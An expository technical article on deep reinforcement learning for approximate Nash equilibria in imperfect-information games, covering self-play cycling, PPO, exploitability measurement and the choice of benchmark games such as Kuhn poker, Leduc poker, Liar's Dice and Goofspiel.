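# Deep reinforcement learning for approximate Nash equilibria in imperfect-information games: benchmark games and fair comparison of methods

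## Hidden information, equilibrium, and why plain self-play fails

In an imperfect-information game, players know different things or move simultaneously. Poker is a familiar example, because each player holds cards the other cannot see, and rock-paper-scissors is one of the smallest. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used deep reinforcement learning to train neural networks on such games by having them play against themselves, often for millions of moves. The usual aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

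Researchers mostly compare the many training methods for approximating Nash equilibria on small games such as Kuhn poker (three cards), Leduc poker (six cards), Liar's Dice and Goofspiel (a bidding game), because a computer can calculate exactly how far a trained strategy is from equilibrium in these games.

### Rock-paper-scissors and one hand of Kuhn poker

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. A *policy* gives a probability for each legal action, and the *expected return* is the average payoff per game when two given policies play each other repeatedly. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors, played for one point a game, shows rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper then earns 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a point per game on average, rock earns nothing and scissors loses a quarter. The *best response*, the policy that earns the most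 against that opponent, is therefore to show paper every time, but an opponent who notices can win every game by showing scissors. The game's Nash equilibrium is the pair of policies in which both players show each sign a third of the time, because this is the only pair where neither player has a better reply.

In symbols, write J(π₁, π₂) for player 1's expected return when player 1 uses policy π₁ and player 2 uses π₂. The pair (π₁\*, π₂\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every alternative π₁ and π₂,

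J(π₁, π₂\*) ≤ J(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≤ J(π₁\*, π₂).

Rock-paper-scissors has one decision per player, while poker has several, each made on partial knowledge. Kuhn's 1950 paper *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* simplified the game enough to solve it by hand. Each player puts in one chip and draws one card from a pack of three, now usually labelled jack, queen and king. The players then take turns to bet one more chip or pass. Two passes or two bets in a row end the hand, and the higher card wins. Passing after the other player's bet also ends the hand, and the passer loses the chip they put in at the start.

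Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker draws the queen and passes, and player 2 bets. Player 1 can't tell whether player 2 holds the jack or the king. An *information state* is everything a player has observed and done so far, so player 1 is in the same information state in both cases. A policy for Kuhn poker is therefore a betting probability for each information state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts twelve information states, six per player.

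Even in a game this small, player 2 must sometimes bluff to avoid being exploited. If player 2 bets after a pass only with the king, player 1 can fold the queen to every bet. Suppose player 2 stops bluffing but otherwise plays the equilibrium strategy. A best-responding player 1 then folds the queen to every bet, opens with a bet on every king, and wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of losing 1/18. Bluffing with every jack also fails. Half the bets that a queen faces would then come from jacks, so player 1 would call, and player 2 would lose two chips by bluffing into a queen instead of one by passing. In equilibrium, player 2 bluffs with one jack in three. Bets after a pass then come from kings three times as often as from jacks, so calling with a queen wins two chips a quarter of the time and loses two chips the rest, an average of −1. Folding also loses one chip, so player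 1 can't exploit player 2 by always calling or always folding.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026), a study of poker agents, lists the equilibrium in full. The entries below are probabilities of betting (or calling), and *b* can be any number from 0 to 1/3:

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, opening | *b* | 0 | 3*b* |
| Player 1, passed and now facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 + *b* | 1 |
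| Player 2, after a pass | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 2, facing a bet | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

So there are infinitely many equilibria, and in all of them player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. Kuhn attributed this loss to player 1 having to act first.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Against a known opponent, the best response earns more than an equilibrium policy does. The trouble is that the opponent usually isn't known. The case for equilibrium rests on von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, state for two-player zero-sum games as

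max over π₁ of min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of J(π₁, π₂).

The number on both sides is the *value* of the game. Player 1 can guarantee at least the value even if the opponent knows player 1's policy and replies perfectly, and player 2 can stop player 1 from getting more. In Kuhn poker the value is −1/18. If the players swap seats half the time, the seat advantage cancels, and an equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against any opponent.

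An equilibrium strategy does not necessarily exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who shows each sign a third of the time only breaks even against one who always shows rock. In poker, some mistakes, such as calling a bet with a jack when the opponent holds a king, lose money to an equilibrium player who makes no adjustment. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that in complex games a policy that is merely close to equilibrium tends to win reliably in practice. The equilibrium guarantee no longer holds with three or more players, or with players who share interests, because two opponents can change their play together, and partners can fail to coordinate if each follows a different equilibrium.

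### Learning from sampled hands

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes, acts and receives a reward, and an update then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. In *self-play*, the opponent is a copy of the same program. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider definition that also allows past versions of the program as opponents. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, taking a description of the information state as input and returning action probabilities. A table would be enough for Kuhn poker, which has twelve information states, but Rudolph and colleagues also work with a version of Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player, that has 15.7 million. A network uses the same weights for every information state, so it can produce a reasonable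 action in one that never came up in training.

Most of the methods that matter later build on the *policy gradient*. The program plays a batch of hands with its current policy. For every decision in the batch it estimates the *advantage*, written A: how much better the chosen action turned out than the policy's usual result from that information state. (A second network, the critic, usually supplies the estimate of the usual result.) The update then moves the network's weights θ in the direction

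g = average over the batch of ∇ log π(a | s) · A,

where π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action a in information state s, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, actions with a negative one less so.

It is tempting to take many such steps on one batch, because playing the hands costs time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that this often produces destructively large changes to the policy. Their remedy, PPO, is now the standard policy-gradient method. It tracks the ratio r between an action's new probability and its probability when the program played the batch, and it maximises

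min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ),

where the clip function holds r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Say the old policy bet a queen half the time, betting turned out well, and ε is 0.2. The objective rises until the betting probability reaches 0.6 and is flat from there on. Had betting turned out badly, it would go flat below 0.4. PPO can therefore make several passes over the same batch, in small random portions, with much less risk.

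Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Without clipping or any other limit on policy changes, the average score was −0.39, worse than random, though one task accounts for much of that. With clipping, the average was 0.76 for ε = 0.1, 0.82 for ε = 0.2 and 0.70 for ε = 0.3. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping removes the incentive to move the probability ratio further outside the clipping range but does not bound the ratio itself, and an update that improves the policy in one state can push the ratio in another well outside it.

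PPO's objective also includes an *entropy bonus*, a small multiple of the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how random a policy is. It is zero for a policy that always does the same thing and highest for one that picks uniformly. Schulman and colleagues offer the bonus as a way to keep the program exploring, and they left it out of their robotics tests. Those tests therefore don't show how much entropy is needed in poker, where the right policy is itself random.

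The *batch size* is the number of decisions the program samples before each round of updates, which controls how noisy its estimates are. A player wins or loses one or two chips on each hand of Kuhn poker, so the average over 1,000 hands is uncertain by roughly 0.03 to 0.06 of a chip, which is comparable to the game's value of 0.056. The *learning rate* is the size of each step along the gradient. With a high rate, the program learns fast but overshoots. A low rate and a large batch help a lot in a single-player task, but they don't fix a problem that arises when the program plays against a copy of itself.

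### Matching pennies, step by step

In matching pennies, each player secretly turns a coin to heads or tails. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses a penny to player 2 if they differ. Let p be player 1's probability of heads and q player 2's. Player 1's expected return is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2.

Now give each player plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.125. Player 1's slope is 2(2q − 1) and player 2's is −2(2p − 1), so the updates are

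p ← p + 0.25 (2q − 1), q ← q − 0.25 (2p − 1),

and both players compute their step from the other's *old* policy. Start almost at the equilibrium, with player 1 slightly fond of heads:

| Step | p | q | Distance from (1/2, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.400 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.525 | 0.363 | 0.140 |
| 4 | 0.456 | 0.350 | 0.156 |
| 5 | 0.381 | 0.372 | 0.175 |
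| 6 | 0.317 | 0.431 | 0.195 |
| 7 | 0.283 | 0.523 | 0.218 |
| 8 | 0.294 | 0.631 | 0.244 |

Player 2 moves towards tails to punish player 1's heads. Player 1 wins by matching, so it follows and overshoots to tails, and player 2 goes back to heads. The cycle repeats, moving a little further from equilibrium each time. At step 16 the update rule would push player 2's probability of heads below zero, so the probability is set to zero. Player 2 now shows tails every time, and an opponent who knows this wins every round. From there the two players cycle along the edge of the strategy space, from one near-deterministic policy to the next.

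Each step here improves the player's return against the current opponent, and the table has no sampling noise because the gradients are exact. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, analysed the simplest game of this kind, in which one player minimises the product of two numbers and the other maximises it. They proved that each simultaneous step with learning rate η multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by exactly 1 + η². The slopes in matching pennies are four times as steep, so the factor there is 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 per step. A smaller learning rate slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. At a tenth of the rate, a full turn takes about 126 steps instead of 14, and the distance grows by 17% per turn instead of more than fourfold.

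Taking turns helps but does not bring the players to equilibrium. If player 2 waits to see player 1's new policy before updating, the same start leads to a closed loop whose distance from equilibrium stays between 0.089 and 0.115 forever. Gidel and colleagues also prove that alternating updates stay bounded but do not converge.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues showed that cycling persists across a large family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader", in which each player favours whatever would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for being too deterministic. In continuous time, in any zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, whatever the penalty. The penalty in these rules stays the same size while the accumulated payoffs grow, so its influence weakens. The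 regularisation that does stop cycling pulls the policy towards a reference policy at every update, with a strength that keeps pace with the payoffs.

Discrete steps make things worse, as in the table. *Multiplicative weights*, from the same family, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff. It drifts to the boundary even when the equilibrium is fully mixed, a result that *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) sharpens for almost all zero-sum games. Games with more than two actions have similar problems. In the experiments of *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), the naive method circles the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors.

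A PPO run on poker adds a network, noisy batches and clipping to the simple setting in this table, but none of them removes the rotation, which comes from the game. For years researchers took this as a reason to rule out PPO-style self-play in games with hidden information. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that this conclusion was too broad, and that much of the failure came from running PPO with the weak entropy bonus that suits single-player tasks.

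### Last iterate and average policy

The *last iterate* is the policy at the end of training, and the *average policy* is the average of all the policies along the way. In the matching-pennies run, after thirteen updates (nearly one full turn), the last iterate is p = 0.91, q = 0.61. The average of the fourteen policies up to then is p = 0.51, q = 0.55, because the circling policies cancel out.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) cites a known guarantee for simultaneous gradient steps in games where the strategies are probabilities. After T updates, the average policy's distance from equilibrium shrinks like 1/√T, so getting ten times closer takes a hundred times as many updates. The paper proves that alternating updates improve the rate to 1/T when the equilibrium gives every action some probability. The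 survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) also reports the 1/√T rate for multiplicative weights, and lists convergence of the last iterate as a separate, harder problem. The step size has to suit the run length, and the bounds on probabilities matter because in the unbounded game of Gidel and colleagues, even the average of simultaneous updates diverges.

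The average policy is hard to obtain with neural networks. Averaging the weights of a thousand networks does not average their policies, and the convergence proofs for averages rely on a convexity that, as *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes, sequential games lack. Averaging the probabilities at each information state is also wrong. Suppose one Kuhn poker policy always passes with a queen and then folds to a bet, while another always bets with a queen but would call if it had passed. Averaging them state by state gives a policy that calls half the time after passing. But only the folding policy ever reaches that state, so the true average never calls. Rudolph and colleagues give the correct method, which is to pick one of the past policies at random before each hand and play it to the end. This requires keeping every past policy or training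 another network to imitate the mixture. As Savcı (2026) observes in *GARIP*, deep reinforcement learning in practice keeps the last network, so the last iterate has to be good.

Training therefore aims at a policy with low *exploitability*, meaning that an opponent who knows the policy, responds optimally and plays both seats equally often wins little from it on average. Reddi, Peters and D'Eramo (2026), in *BluffJAX*, a software suite of hidden-information games, put the exploitability of a uniformly random Kuhn poker player at 0.4583 chips per hand, while an equilibrium scores zero. The learning program uses only sampled play and never lists all the possible hands, whereas Kuhn listed the 27 deterministic strategies of player 1 and the 64 of player 2. A separate program goes through every hand in the benchmark games, but only to score the result.

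## Choosing the benchmark games

A game is useful for comparing training methods if a program can compute a strategy's exact exploitability in it, and if good and bad methods get clearly different scores. Most researchers take their games from OpenSpiel, an open-source library that DeepMind released in 2019 with solvers, scoring routines and dozens of games. Two papers that use the same library can still test on different versions of a game, because many games have settings that change their size or equilibrium. In many papers "Liar's Dice" means a game with 24,576 information states, but *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with about 2.9 × 10²⁰.

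### Rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker

Rock-paper-scissors is the easiest way to see that plain self-play can cycle, but it is a poor test of the many training methods that stop the cycling by pulling the policy towards the uniform policy. The uniform policy is the equilibrium of this game, so even a very strong pull doesn't move the solution away from equilibrium, and the results can't show whether the strength of the pull was set well.

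*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) fixes this in rock-paper-scissors by doubling every payoff that involves one move, say scissors. At equilibrium both players then play scissors a fifth of the time, and rock and paper two fifths each, so the uniform policy loses a third of a point per game to a best response. An entropy bonus now also moves the players away from equilibrium. If each player maximises payoff plus 0.2 times the entropy of their policy, both settle on about 42% rock, 37% paper and 21% scissors, which loses 0.04 points per game to a best response. In the ordinary game, the same bonus leaves both players exactly at equilibrium.

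Kuhn poker adds private cards and bluffing. As the table of its equilibria showed, player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium policies. Two training runs can reach equilibrium with different policies for player 1, so distance from one published solution is a bad score. Player 2's policy is the same in every equilibrium, which gives a quick check on new code. If exploitability is close to zero, player 2 must be bluffing with about a third of the jacks after player 1 passes.

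A player makes at most two decisions in a hand of Kuhn poker, and all twelve information states come up constantly during training. The game therefore does not test exploration, memory or generalisation. It tests whether a method can mix actions at roughly the right frequencies, and a method that fails has a bug or badly chosen settings.

### Leduc poker, with 936 or 288 information states

Leduc poker has two betting rounds and a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. *Student of Games* (2021) gives the full rules. Each player puts in one chip, draws a card and bets. The dealer then turns up one public card, and the players bet again. A raise is two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two raises per round, so a player can lose up to 13 chips. A card that matches the public card makes a pair and wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. Suits don't matter.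 Player 1 loses about 0.087 chips per hand at equilibrium, according to a solver run by Kujur (2026) in *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*.

Kujur counts 288 information states, while Rudolph and colleagues count 936. Both counts are correct, but only the larger one distinguishes suits. Each betting round has six decision points, and the first round can end in five ways without a fold. With six distinct cards, the first round has 6 × 6 = 36 information states and the second has 6 private cards × 5 possible public cards × 5 first-round histories × 6 decision points = 900, for a total of 936. If cards of the same rank are treated as identical, the first round has 3 × 6 = 18 and the second has 3 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 270, for a total of 288.

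Merging the suits does not change the value of the game or the exploitability of a policy that ignores suits. But it makes training slightly easier because the network no longer has to learn that suits are irrelevant.

Some implementations merge more than suits. *Pgx* (2023), a collection of games that run on graphics processors, gives the network only the rank of the private card, the rank of the public card, and the chips each player has put in. If both players have put in three chips when the second round starts, either player 1 raised and player 2 called, or player 1 checked and then called player 2's raise. The network can't distinguish these two sequences from its inputs, which reduce the five betting sequences that lead to the second round to three cases. It may therefore be unable to reach zero exploitability, however long it trains.

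Leduc poker is a better test of bluffing than Kuhn poker, since a hand's strength can change halfway through: a jack is the worst card until a second jack turns up. It is also the best game for comparison with older results, since 18 of the 24 earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues list report exact exploitability on it. Like Kuhn poker, though, it is small enough for a training run to visit every information state many times.

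### Liar's Dice with one die each

Each player privately rolls a six-sided die. The players then take turns claiming how many of the two dice show a given face, such as "one four" or "two threes". Every claim must raise the quantity, or keep the quantity and raise the face. Instead of making a claim, a player can call "liar", and both players then reveal their dice. If the last claim was true, the claimant wins. Otherwise, the caller wins.

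The number of information states follows from the rule that each claim must be higher than the last. A history of claims is therefore a subset of the twelve possible claims in rising order, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 histories. Multiplying by the six possible rolls gives 24,576 information states. The same calculation gives 1,024 for four-sided dice and 15.7 million for two five-sided dice per player, which allow 15 distinct hands and 20 claims. Yu and colleagues' much larger version has five six-sided dice per player.

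Kujur's solver computes a value of about −0.076 for player 1 under rules without wild dice. OpenSpiel's version treats the highest face as wild, meaning that it counts towards every claim, so its value may differ.

Liar's Dice tests bluffing over long sequences of bids. Many of its information states arise only after a series of unusual bids, so a training program seldom sees them and has to generalise from more common ones. Only the opening roll is hidden, and every later action is public, so the game can't test whether a method can handle an opponent's hidden moves.

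### Small Goofspiel

In Goofspiel, each player holds cards numbered 1 to N and bids for prizes worth 1 to N points. Each round, one prize comes up, both players choose a card simultaneously, and the higher card wins the prize. Both cards are then discarded. *The Game of Pure Strategy is solved!* (2012) describes the original game, in which each player has thirteen cards, the prizes come up in random order, players see each other's bids, and a tie splits the prize. Benchmark versions usually give each player three, four or five cards.

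In Goofspiel, whether a player needs to randomise depends on the number of cards. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023) points out that a player can beat any deterministic policy in the full 13-card game by bidding one rank higher each time and throwing away the lowest card when the opponent plays the king. Against an opponent who always bids the card that matches the prize, this strategy wins by 78 points to 13.

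In three-card Goofspiel, bidding each card on the prize of the same value never loses, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The counter-strategy, which bids one card higher than the opponent and plays its lowest card against the opponent's highest, only draws 3–3 against this policy. With four cards, the counter-strategy gives up one prize worth at most four of the ten points, so it beats every deterministic policy and every equilibrium requires randomising. This holds for any prize order. A test of mixing therefore needs at least four cards, because a method that wrongly collapses to a deterministic policy can still look perfect with three.

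Many benchmark versions of Goofspiel also announce only who won each bid, not which cards were played. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) notes that after a losing bid, the opponent might have played any higher card. Players therefore have to remember past bids and infer which cards the opponent has left. If you hold cards 1 to 4, bid the 2 and lose, the opponent has spent the 3 or the 4. If you then bid the 3 and tie, the opponent must have played the 4 first and the 3 second, so your 4 is certain to win the next prize. Hidden-bid Goofspiel tests this kind of inference about past actions better than Leduc poker or Liar's Dice.

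The prize order has a large effect on the size of Goofspiel. With four cards, hidden bids and a fixed prize order, each player has 1 information state before the first bid, 10 before the second (four cards, with two or three possible outcomes each) and 70 before the third. The last bid is automatic, so there are 81 per player and 162 in total. If the order is random, players can have seen 4, 12 or 24 different prize sequences at those three points, and the total rises to 3,608. *Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) uses both orders and notes that a fixed descending order removes chance from the game.

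*Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games* (2019) lists 2,124 information states for fixed-order Goofspiel with five cards and 3,608 for random-order Goofspiel with four. When both versions use four cards, the random-order game has 22 times as many information states, rather than the 70% more that a direct comparison of the listed counts would give.

Other rules also vary. The five-card game in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018) has prizes in ascending order, splits them after a tie, and pays each player the difference in points. *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) discards tied prizes and counts only who wins. An exploitability of 0.1 therefore means a tenth of a point in the first game and a fraction of a win in the second.

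Printing the exact OpenSpiel game string, which loads the game with all its settings, solves this problem. This matters most for Goofspiel, because the library's defaults (thirteen cards, random order and open bids) produce a game far too large to score exactly. The strings below load small versions that suit exact comparison.

| Game | OpenSpiel string | Information states | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
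| Kuhn poker | `kuhn_poker` | 12 | −1/18 |
| Leduc poker, suits distinct | `leduc_poker` | 936 | about −0.087 |
| Liar's Dice, one die each | `liars_dice(numdice=1,dice_sides=6)` | 24,576 | about −0.076 without wild dice |
| Goofspiel, four cards, hidden bids, descending prizes | `turn_based_simultaneous_game(game=goofspiel(imp_info=True,num_cards=4,points_order=descending))` | 162 | 0 |

The outer part of the Goofspiel string turns each simultaneous bid into two consecutive moves, with the first hidden from the second player. Researchers should also run OpenSpiel's counting script, as Yu and colleagues did for Kuhn and Leduc poker, and report the number of information states it finds, because a wrong setting is usually obvious from that number.

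### Five larger games with exact scores

For a long time it was impractical to score a policy exactly on much larger games. OpenSpiel's best-response routine runs out of memory on all five games in the next table, but Rudolph and colleagues wrote a faster program that scores a policy on any of them in under two minutes on ordinary hardware.

One of the five games is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are board games on a 3×3 grid in which neither player sees the other's pieces. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players try to get three in a row. In Dark Hex, the cells are hexagons, and player 1 tries to connect the top edge to the bottom while player 2 tries to connect left to right.

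When a player tries to move onto a cell that the opponent already holds, the player learns that the cell is taken. Under the classical rules, the player then picks another cell, and so can probe for the opponent's pieces without losing a turn. Under the *abrupt* rules, the player loses the turn.

| Game | States | Information states | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 235.93 million | 15.73 million | 0.018 |
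| Dark Hex 3×3 | 19.12 billion | 6.07 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex 3×3 | 29.31 billion | 27.33 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.93 billion | 5.99 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.12 billion | 23.31 million | 0.550 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so player 1 has a large advantage in every game except Liar's Dice. The ratio between the two middle columns roughly measures how much information is hidden from the players. Liar's Dice has 15 states for each information state, one per possible opposing hand, while Dark Hex has more than 3,000. The board games are a much harder test of inference about hidden moves. Moves in Liar's Dice are public. Its value is nearly even, so a player in either seat can gain from better play.

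Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic policy for Dark Hex on the 3×3 board with which player 1 wins every game, whatever player 2 does. Player 1 therefore doesn't need a mixed strategy. Player 2's policy can't affect exploitability, because a best-responding player 1 always wins, so a good score is evidence only about player 1's policy. The winning policy doesn't carry over to the abrupt version, where a player can lose turns, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that no such policy exists on a 4×4 board.

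As in Leduc poker, the network's inputs need care. In Yu and colleagues' abrupt board games, the network receives nine numbers, one per cell, marking the cell as unknown, the player's own piece or a discovered opposing piece. These allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 different inputs for the 27 million information states of abrupt Dark Hex, because they omit the order of moves and any lost turns. Two papers can therefore both report exact exploitability on abrupt Dark Hex even though their networks receive different information.

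OpenSpiel includes all of these games except abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which Rudolph and colleagues supply. They acknowledge that four of the five games are rather alike. Winning on all four board games is therefore weaker evidence for a method than winning on four dissimilar games would be.

### Making a small game harder

A small game can also be a hard test. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) describes two changes that make a small game harder to learn while still allowing its exact score to be computed.

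The simpler change adds a *forfeit* action to every decision. A player who forfeits ends the game and scores one point less than the worst result in the original game. In Kuhn poker the worst result is losing two chips, so forfeiting loses three. Since forfeiting is worse than any alternative, a player at equilibrium never does it, and the original strategy problem is unchanged. Kuhn poker still has twelve information states, each with one more action, so the usual scoring program still works.

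In rock-paper-scissors with an added forfeit action, the uniform policy forfeits a quarter of its games, so pulling a policy towards uniform hurts its performance. This game can therefore distinguish a fixed uniform reference policy from one that adapts, which plain rock-paper-scissors can't.

The other change builds on the forfeit by putting a small navigation task before each action. At each decision, the player starts at a fixed point on a grid with one marked square per action, all equally far away, and has a fixed number of steps. Finishing on a marked square selects its action, and finishing anywhere else is a forfeit. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) uses a 5×5 grid for Kuhn poker, with four steps and two marked squares, each four steps away. The player can move left, right, up or down, or stay put, so there are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences, at most six of which end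 on any given marked square. A program that moves at random therefore forfeits at least 98% of its decisions and rarely gets far enough to learn anything about poker.

Lanier and colleagues also use distances of 10 and 20 steps, with exactly enough steps to cover them. At a distance of 20, a random walk with the same five moves ends on a given marked square about twice in a billion attempts.

Exact scoring is still possible because players navigate alone and can't see each other on the grid. For each information state of the original game, a program reads the policy's move probabilities at every cell and time step and calculates how likely the player is to finish on each marked square. This gives an ordinary policy for the forfeit game, which the usual program can score. For Maidment and colleagues' Kuhn poker, this takes at most 12 × 25 × 4 = 1,200 evaluations of the network, which is trivial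 compared with training.

These navigation games are a demanding test of exploration and long action sequences. Their underlying strategic problem is still Kuhn poker or four-card Goofspiel, so they don't test inference about an opponent. A method could do well on them by being good at navigating a grid.

### Picking a set

A sensible rule is to write down what the method should do better than its rivals, then include at least one game where that ability determines the score and one where it should give no advantage. For example, the benchmark for a method that adapts the reference policy should include a forfeit game. It should also include a game with few bad actions, where the old uniform reference should do just as well. Rock-paper-scissors with equal payoffs shouldn't count towards the result in either case.

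For a general comparison, Kuhn poker is worth running first to catch bugs, and Leduc poker allows comparison with older results. Four-card Goofspiel with hidden bids adds inference about past moves. Among the large games, two-dice Liar's Dice and one abrupt board game cover most of the variety with two fifths of the compute needed to run all five. Classical Dark Hex is the easiest to leave out, because half of the learned policy has no effect on the score.

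At least one game should be kept out of tuning. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to write and revise tabular solvers on one group of games, then tested them on another. Removing one component, which tracked how volatile the learning was, lowered the score by 0.84 on the search games and by only 0.03 on the test games, so the component had mostly fitted the search games. The paper lists as a limitation that both groups came from the same three families. The held-out game should therefore differ in kind from the tuning games, because another size of the same game is a weaker check.

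## Measuring exploitability

With J(π₁, π₂) again standing for player 1's expected return, Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability, the average winnings of a best response that plays each seat half the time, as

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ · [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ].

The max term is player 1's return from playing a best response to π₂. The min term is player 1's return from playing π₁ when player 2 plays a best response. Player 2 wins whatever player 1 loses, so subtracting the min term adds player 2's winnings.

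Yu and colleagues instead start from each player's *gain*, which is how much the player's return would increase if they switched to a best response while the other player's policy stayed fixed. Player 1's gain is max J(π₁′, π₂) − J(π₁, π₂), and player 2's gain is J(π₁, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′). The sum of the two gains is called *NashConv*. The J(π₁, π₂) terms cancel in the sum, so exploitability is half of NashConv in a two-player zero-sum game. Neither gain can be negative, because a player can always keep their current policy, and both are zero if and only if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

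### A worked example: random play in Kuhn poker

Suppose both players in Kuhn poker toss a coin for every decision. Each has put in one chip and a bet adds one more, so a player who folds loses one chip and the loser of a called bet loses two.

A best response in the first seat bets with the jack and the queen, and can either bet or pass with the king. With the jack, a bet wins one chip when player 2 folds and loses two when player 2 calls, which averages ½ · 1 − ½ · 2 = −½. Passing with the jack always loses one chip, because the jack loses the showdown if player 2 passes, and folding loses the least if player 2 bets. With the queen, player 2 is equally likely to hold the jack or the king, so showdowns average zero and player 1 profits only when player 2 folds. A bet therefore earns ½ and a pass earns 0. With the king, betting and passing both earn 3/2.

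| Best responder's card | Bet | Pass | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Queen | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| King | 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 |

The three cards are equally likely, so the best response earns (−1/2 + 1/2 + 3/2) / 3 = 1/2 a chip per hand.

The best-responding player in the second seat moves after player 1. Player 1 bets half the time with every card, so the bet gives no information about the card.

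| Best responder's card | Call a bet | Fold to a bet | Bet after a pass | Pass after a pass | Average with the better replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −2 | −1 | −1/2 | −1 | −3/4 |
| Queen | 0 | −1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| King | 2 | −1 | 3/2 | 1 | 7/4 |

The average over the cards is (−3/4 + 1/4 + 7/4) / 3 = 5/12. NashConv is 1/2 + 5/12 = 11/12, and exploitability is half of that, 11/24, or about 0.458. Reddi and colleagues give the same figure for random play.

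Adding the players' gains gives the same total. When both players act at random, showdown payoffs average zero, so only folds affect the average payoff. Player 2 folds in a quarter of the hands and player 1 in an eighth, so player 1 earns an average of 1/8 of a chip per hand. Player 1's gain is therefore 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 and player 2's is 5/12 + 1/8 = 13/24, which add up to 11/12.

Recording the two best-response values separately is useful because comparing each with the value of the game shows which player's policy is worse. At equilibrium, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. A best response to player 2's random policy wins 1/2, so that policy gives away 1/2 + 1/18 = 5/9 of a chip. Player 1's random policy gives away 5/12 − 1/18 = 13/36. Random play is therefore considerably worse in the second seat than in the first, and the single figure of 0.458 doesn't show this difference.

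### Comparing scores across papers

Many papers report NashConv as "exploitability" without halving it. Savcı reports an exploitability of 1.999 for plain self-play in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always shows the same sign loses one point per game to a best response. Half of NashConv can't exceed 1 in that game, so 1.999 must be the full NashConv. Savcı describes his exact poker scores as NashConv too, so his 0.074 on Leduc poker corresponds to an exploitability of 0.037. Rudolph and colleagues use both forms. Their definition halves NashConv, but the formula in their description of the scoring program doesn't.

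Scoring uniformly random play in Kuhn poker is a good test of whether a program computes exploitability or NashConv. The result should be 0.458 for exploitability and 0.917 for NashConv.

Payoff units cause a similar problem. Yu and colleagues divide Leduc payoffs by 20 for training, and scale no-limit Texas hold'em payoffs by the size of a player's stack of chips. A program that scored a Leduc policy with those training payoffs would report a twentieth of its exploitability in chips. *AlphaExploitem* gives its main results in big blinds (poker's standard betting unit) per hand. A score of 0.1 is much smaller relative to the possible losses in Leduc poker, where a player can lose 13 chips in a hand, than in Liar's Dice, where a player can lose at most 1. One remedy is to show the uniform policy's exploitability next to each result, as Rudolph and colleagues do in their charts, so that readers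 can see how much training has improved on random play.

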